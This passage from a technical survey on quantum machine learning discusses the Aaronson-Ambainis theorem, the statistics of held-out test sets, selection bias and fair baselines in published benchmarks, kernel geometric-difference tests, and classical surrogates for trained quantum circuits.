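The theorem's lower bound applies to specially constructed data, so a classical method could fail on those data and still handle film reviews in little memory. The tests partly address this weakness. Zhao and colleagues tried two streaming methods that track the most informative features. These raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points at intermediate memory sizes and by 0.2 points at the largest. The researchers did not test methods designed for a particular data set, so the measured saving is relative to general-purpose methods.

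### Speedups without structure

The separations above all depend on a special feature of the task or the data. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, November 2026) settled a question from 2008 about how much quantum computers can gain over classical ones without such structure. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the proof assistant Lean verified it. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives another proof.

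The result concerns algorithms that give a yes-or-no answer after reading some bits of an input, where a quantum algorithm can read many positions in superposition. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries. Then a deterministic classical algorithm can estimate its probability of answering "yes" to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of all possible inputs, with at most

(4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴·δ⁸)

queries. For fixed ε and δ, the classical number is at most a fixed power of the quantum one, so an exponential saving in queries is impossible on most inputs.

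The proof treats the probability of answering "yes" as a function of the input bits, which is a polynomial of degree at most 2T with values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. Turturean proves that if the polynomial has variance v and degree at most d, some bit has influence at least (v/d)⁷. *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) notes that the earlier general bound shrank exponentially with the degree.

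The classical algorithm reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial and repeats until the remaining polynomial hardly varies, then returns that polynomial's average. For example, the average of many bits has no influential bit, but it is close to one half for most inputs, so the algorithm can return one half without reading any bits.

The theorem's bound is too large for practical use. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 7 × 10³⁴ queries, so it places no useful limit on algorithms whose input has fewer bits than that. The theorem also leaves room for polynomial savings. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, stresses that the theorem limits how often an algorithm reads its input, not its total computing time. Even finding the most influential bit could take exponentially many steps.

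Exponential savings in queries remain possible when the input belongs to a rare, structured set. With ten-bit inputs, only 1,024 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible labellings are parity rules, so an algorithm can identify a hidden parity rule quickly without contradicting the theorem. The property in Zhao and colleagues' hardest data is also rare. It holds when one list of signs is strongly correlated with the Fourier transform of another, which almost never happens for two random lists.

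Oliveira's targets can be completely random, but the learner returns a whole rule instead of a yes-or-no answer, and its advantage is so small that estimating probabilities to that precision would make the bound exponential. The task of Liu and colleagues falls outside the theorem for a different reason. A classical learner can read every digit of its examples, and its only difficulty is computing the logarithms.

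## Comparing quantum and classical learners on held-out data

The proven separations between quantum and classical learners concern specially constructed tasks, and the generalisation bounds for trained circuits are usually too loose to rank two learners on ordinary data. Researchers therefore estimate risk directly by setting aside part of the data before training and counting the trained model's mistakes on it.

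### What a test set can show

When a rule is fixed before testing, the test cases play no part in choosing it, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without a correction for the size of the hypothesis class. With 1,000 test cases, the test error is within 4.3 percentage points of the risk with 95 per cent confidence.

Suppose a quantum classifier gets 86 per cent of 1,000 test cases right and a classical one gets 84 per cent. The two-point lead is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Estimating both risks to within one percentage point would take about 22,000 test cases.

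A paired comparison is more precise, because cases that both classifiers get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. Suppose the two disagree on only 40 cases, and the quantum classifier is right on 30 of them. If their risks were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2 per cent of the time. If they instead disagree on 200 cases and the quantum classifier is right on 110, the lead is still two points, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 18 per cent of the time under equal risks. Two published accuracies are therefore not enough to judge a small lead, because they do not show how often the classifiers disagree.

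Researchers who compare learning methods, rather than two finished rules, must also account for chance differences between training samples, so they repeat the comparison on several splits of the data. *Benchmarking Quantum Kernel Support Vector Machines Against Classical Baselines on Tabular Data* (2026) used five splits. Even if one method wins on all five, the standard test gives a p-value of 0.0625, so none of the study's 29 comparisons could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. Classical methods were ahead on eight of the nine datasets.

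Choosing among models by their scores on a test set tends to make the winner's accuracy look too high. A researcher who scores 20 models and reports the best is running ERM on the test set. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 84 per cent and make independent mistakes, the best will score about 86 per cent on 1,000 cases, a two-point gain due entirely to chance. The union bound gives the wider error margin needed when comparing that many models.

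| Test cases | Margin for one rule | Margin for the best of 20 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17.5 points | 23.6 points |
| 200 | 9.6 points | 12.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |

The last column is valid only if the researcher fixed all 20 rules before seeing any test score. A researcher who redesigns a circuit after each score is training on the test set, and the margin no longer holds. To avoid this, researchers usually choose settings on separate validation data and use the test set only once.

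Small test sets are common in work on quantum hardware. *Quantum-enhanced satellite image classification* (2026) reports that features computed on IBM quantum processors raise accuracy above a classical baseline of about 84 per cent. The test set has 200 images, so a two-point gain would mean four more images classified correctly.

Selection can also distort a whole literature. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) imagine 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best, alongside one classical model. In this simulation, quantum models average 55 per cent accuracy and classical ones 65 per cent, but the published quantum models average 74 per cent. If the researchers also picked the best of 20 classical models, the published classical average would be about 78 per cent.

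### What a fair comparison keeps equal

Both learners should receive the same training examples and the same effort in tuning settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate. Bowles and colleagues found that the accuracy of some models ranged from near guessing to near perfect depending on these settings. Unequal tuning can favour either side. *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* finds that quantum methods rarely show a consistent or significant gain once researchers tune the classical ones carefully. *Empirical Evaluation of Quantum Kernel Methods for Classification* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which researchers tune the classical method but leave the quantum circuit and its input scaling fixed.

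Preprocessing can change the task. The MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, but simulated circuits can typically handle only tens of features. Bowles and colleagues cite a finding that shrinking the images to 4 × 4 pixels leaves 70 per cent of the test images with an exact copy in the training set. Many quantum studies also test models only on telling two digits apart, and a linear classifier can distinguish 0 from 1 almost perfectly.

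If a classical network compresses the images before a circuit classifies them, the circuit may contribute nothing to a high accuracy. *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026) therefore recommends an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace the quantum part and check whether the result changes. It also recommends repeated runs and tuned classical baselines with an equal computing budget.

The strength of the baseline is harder to standardise. *Do Quantum Transformers Help?* (2026) includes a classical network with roughly 200 parameters, about as many as the median quantum model, but uses default settings for its boosting baselines. Bowles and colleagues reject parameter matching because parameters play different roles in quantum and classical models. Matching can show which design performs better with about 200 parameters, but someone with data to classify has no reason to limit a classical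 network to that size.

*Problem-Dependent Power of Quantum Neural Networks on Multi-Class Classification* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the comparison depends heavily on the task and on which classical model is used. A six-qubit circuit reached 100 per cent test accuracy on parity data and beat small classical networks with similar numbers of parameters. A classical learner that solves linear equations would also have learned the parity rule. On images of nine kinds of clothing, a ten-qubit circuit with 1,500 parameters reached only about 50 per cent test accuracy, well below a convolutional network of similar size. Its training accuracy was also about 50 per cent, so the problem was high training error rather than a large generalisation gap.

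*Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026) reports that quantum models beat classical ones on MNIST, by margins that grow with the number of features or examples. But ordinary convolutional networks already classify about 99.4 per cent of the full-size digits correctly, so a quantum model can lead by more than about 0.6 percentage points only against weaker classical models or on an altered version of the task.

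### Measurement runs and the limits of simulation

Most benchmarks simulate the circuits on ordinary computers. An exact simulator calculates the output probabilities directly, so simulated accuracies leave out measurement noise and hardware errors. Many of the circuits belong to quantum kernel methods. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a quantum kernel computes this similarity from the overlap of their encoded states. A training set of 250 examples has 31,125 pairs, so at 1,000 runs per pair a device would need about 31 million runs for one choice of settings.

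Running times are misleading in the other direction, because simulating a circuit is much slower than running a comparable classical model. *SAFE Quantum Machine Learning with Variational Quantum Classifiers* (2026) omits them for this reason. In the study with 29 comparisons, computing a quantum kernel took ten times as long as computing a classical one, but this reflects the speed of the simulator rather than that of a quantum computer.

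Simulation also keeps the experiments small. Bowles and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours on ten processor cores for each choice of settings, and their largest circuit had 18 qubits. Researchers can avoid simulating a circuit if they can prove what it would output, as in the film-review and RNA tests of quantum oracle sketching.

### Twelve quantum models on 160 datasets

Bowles and colleagues began with 55 papers on quantum machine learning that used "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40 per cent claimed that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three found that it did not. To test whether quantum models do better, they narrowed some 3,500 papers down to 29 that were well cited and proposed a quantum classifier for ordinary data. They drew 15 of these at random and were able to implement 11, which gave them 12 models: seven trained circuits, three kernel methods and two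 convolutional networks.

The 160 datasets come from six yes-or-no tasks:

- separating points with a flat boundary
- telling noisy images of bars from images of stripes
- telling a handwritten 3 from a 5 in reduced images
- classifying points by a rule that depends on a few hidden coordinates
- telling two curves apart in a space of many dimensions
- deciding whether a point lies on the positive side of an even number of planes

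Within each task, the datasets vary in number of features or difficulty. The classical models were a simple neural network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and a small convolutional network. All were ordinary versions rather than the best available. Every model went through a full grid search of its settings with five-fold cross-validation, although runtime limits kept some models out of some tests.

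The classical model had the best average rank in all three families. The neural network came first in four of the seven benchmarks for trained circuits and second in the other three, behind a hybrid that places a quantum circuit between two classical layers. When Bowles and colleagues replaced the circuit in this hybrid with another classical layer, the resulting model transformed a simple dataset in much the same way. The quantum models did not catch up as the tasks became harder. Nearly all of them did badly on the flat-boundary task, probably because circuits that encode inputs as angles produce periodic boundaries.

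The study then removed entanglement. Qubits are entangled when their joint state cannot be captured by describing each one separately. Without entanglement, a classical computer can simulate the qubits one at a time, however many there are. An unentangled kernel method ranked above all three quantum kernel methods and second only to the support vector machine. An unentangled trained circuit did consistently worse than only two of the seven quantum circuits, and occasionally worse than a third. Removing the entangling gates from those three made no difference to the hybrid but lowered the accuracy of the other two on the digit images. So entanglement, or something else the gates contributed, helped some models, but not enough to beat the classical network.

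The result on any single dataset in the study is weak evidence. Of the 160 datasets, 95 have only 300 examples, with at most 60 for testing, so each accuracy measured on them is uncertain by at least 17 percentage points. The consistency of the rankings is stronger evidence, but the datasets cover only six kinds of task, so they are not 160 independent tests. The search may also have undertuned some quantum models, because a later check found that rescaling the inputs sometimes improved them. The results show that these designs have no general advantage on small problems, but not how larger circuits would behave.

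### Benchmarks from 2026

The newest benchmark, *A fermionic framework for quantum machine learning benchmarks* (Gince, Sarkar and Kourtis, 2026), makes the entanglement test more precise. Removing all entanglement changes a circuit drastically, and some entangled circuits are easy to simulate, so the paper instead replaces a quantum model's gates with matchgates, which correspond to the behaviour of non-interacting fermions, a type of particle. Matchgate circuits can produce superposition, interference and entanglement, but a classical computer can track n qubits with a table of 2n × 2n numbers. For 30 qubits, that is 3,600 numbers instead of about a billion amplitudes.

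Gince and colleagues built matchgate counterparts of three quantum models and compared them on 31 versions of five datasets, using 20 data splits. They looked at the test results only after choosing the models' settings. The counterpart of a generic parametrised circuit tied with its original in 28 of the 31 cases and beat the other two quantum models overall. A tie means that the test found no significant difference, so small differences may remain. A second counterpart beat its original, while the third, based on a circuit family called IQP, did significantly worse than its original. The third counterpart's poor result does not show that the IQP model gained from being hard to simulate, because the first counterpart is easy to simulate and still outperformed the IQP model.

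In *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of quantum and classical models. They found that the quantum models did not outperform the classical ones in overall prediction or training time, but they consider quantum models promising for filtering noise and limiting false positives.

On hardware, *Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers* (2026) found no accuracy advantage over a classical network of matched capacity. Fine-tuning on the device did not measurably improve accuracy, so the paper recommends training on a classical simulator and using the device only for predictions. But if a circuit is small enough to train on a simulator, the simulator can also make its predictions. These studies do not change the 2024 conclusions for ordinary data, and the matchgate results strengthen them.

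### When training data makes up for a quantum computer

*Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2020) shows that a quantum model does not necessarily outperform a classical one when a quantum process generates the labels. Training examples can let a classical learner predict the labels without carrying out the computation that produced them.

In the simplest case, the p features of an input become the amplitudes of a quantum state. A quantum circuit transforms this state, and the label is the average result of measuring it. Computing the label from a description of the circuit is hard in general for a classical computer. If a classical algorithm could do it efficiently for every circuit, classical computers could efficiently solve every yes-or-no problem that quantum computers can. Yet the label is a weighted sum of products of two features, with p² unknown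 weights. For any circuit, a classical learner can fit these weights to an average error of ε with a number of examples proportional to p²/ε².

For richer encodings, Huang and colleagues devised a test that compares kernels. Let K be the table of similarities between the m training inputs, scaled so that its diagonal sums to m, and let y be the list of their labels. The average prediction error is at most of order √(s/m), where

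s = yᵀK⁻¹y.

This number is small when inputs that the kernel treats as similar have similar labels. The geometric difference g is the square root of the largest ratio of the classical s to the quantum s over all labellings. If g is close to 1, the classical kernel's guarantee is about as good as the quantum kernel's, or better, for every labelling.

Suppose there are two training inputs, and the classical kernel gives them a similarity of 0.99 while the quantum kernel gives them 0. If their labels are +1 and −1, the classical s is 200 and the quantum s is 2, so g is 10. If both labels are +1, the classical s is about 1 and the quantum s is still 2, so the classical kernel has the better guarantee. A large g therefore shows that some labels would favour the quantum kernel, but the real labels may not be among them. The classical kernel must also be well tuned, because a narrower one that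 gave the two inputs a similarity of 0 would reduce g to 1.

This explains a weakness of standard quantum kernels. With many qubits, nearly all encoded states barely overlap, so the kernel treats every input as unrelated to every other, which classical kernels can also do. Huang and colleagues instead measured small parts of each encoded state and compared the results, which increased g. In simulations of up to 30 qubits on clothing images, classical methods were best on the real labels and competitive on many labels generated by quantum circuits. The new kernel beat them by more than 20 percentage points when the researchers constructed the labels to favour it, and its lead shrank as the training set grew.

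*Quantum Feature Maps for Graph Machine Learning* (2022), a study on a neutral-atom quantum processor, confirmed that a large geometric difference (g) does not guarantee that a quantum kernel will outperform classical ones. In the study, g was far above 10, but the quantum kernel did not beat the classical kernels on a set of labelled molecules.

### Replacing a trained circuit with a classical copy

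Some quantum models need a quantum computer only for training. *Classical surrogates for quantum learning models* (Schreiber, Eisert and Meyer, 2022) defines a classical surrogate as a classical model that matches a trained quantum model to within ε on every input, with probability at least 1 − δ. The computation needed to build the surrogate must grow at most polynomially with the size of the quantum model.

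Their construction recovers the coefficients of the waves that make up a circuit's output. A circuit that encodes one feature three times has seven coefficients, which can be found by running it at seven evenly spaced inputs and solving a least-squares problem. For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and outputs between −1 and 1, their formula gives about 53,000 runs in total. An ordinary computer can then make every prediction. The method becomes impractical with many features because d such features require 7ᵈ grid points, which is 117,649 for six features and about 8 × 10¹⁶ for twenty.

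The surrogate can also serve as a classical baseline, with its wave coefficients fitted directly to the training data without the circuit. Every function the circuit can produce is a sum of these waves, so the surrogate's best training error is at least as low as the circuit's. With the squared loss, the fitting problem is also convex, so every local minimum is global. A quantum model can still have a lower error on held-out data if the restrictions its gates place on the coefficients suit the data, since a smaller class may have a smaller estimation error. Schreiber and colleagues looked for such an advantage on a synthetic dataset, on the outputs of a random quantum circuit and on California house prices, and found none.

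Training a classical surrogate may still require a quantum computer. *Quantum Supervised Learning* (2024) cites tasks in which a quantum computer trains a model that runs classically but that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no purely classical learner could find efficiently.

### Whether beating classical accuracy is the right goal

In *Is quantum advantage the right goal for quantum machine learning?*, Schuld and Killoran (2022) argue that researchers should stop concentrating on beating classical learners. An advantage is unusually hard to achieve in machine learning because existing methods are strong, inputs are very large and problems lack the neat structure that quantum algorithms exploit. Researchers have to rely on proofs about artificial tasks and experiments on a few qubits, which reveal little about practical problems. Demanding an advantage therefore pushes them towards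 the few cases where they can show one. Schuld and Killoran suggest asking instead which building blocks are best for quantum models, how to explain such models with kernel theory and how to train them with software. For example, research on computing the gradients of circuits made many experiments possible without demonstrating an advantage.

This is a good argument about what to study while quantum computers are small, but researchers still need to measure error. Schuld and Killoran themselves define learning as minimising risk, with ERM as a proxy. A building block that is easy to train is useful for prediction only if the trained model has a low enough risk, and a classical method that achieved the same risk with fewer resources would still be the better choice.

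Researchers can also use held-out data without ranking one learner against another. Bowles and colleagues recommend asking how accuracy on a specific task changes when one alters the model or the data, as they did by removing entanglement. Chang and Cerezo still list how to compare quantum and classical learners empirically as an open problem in the field.
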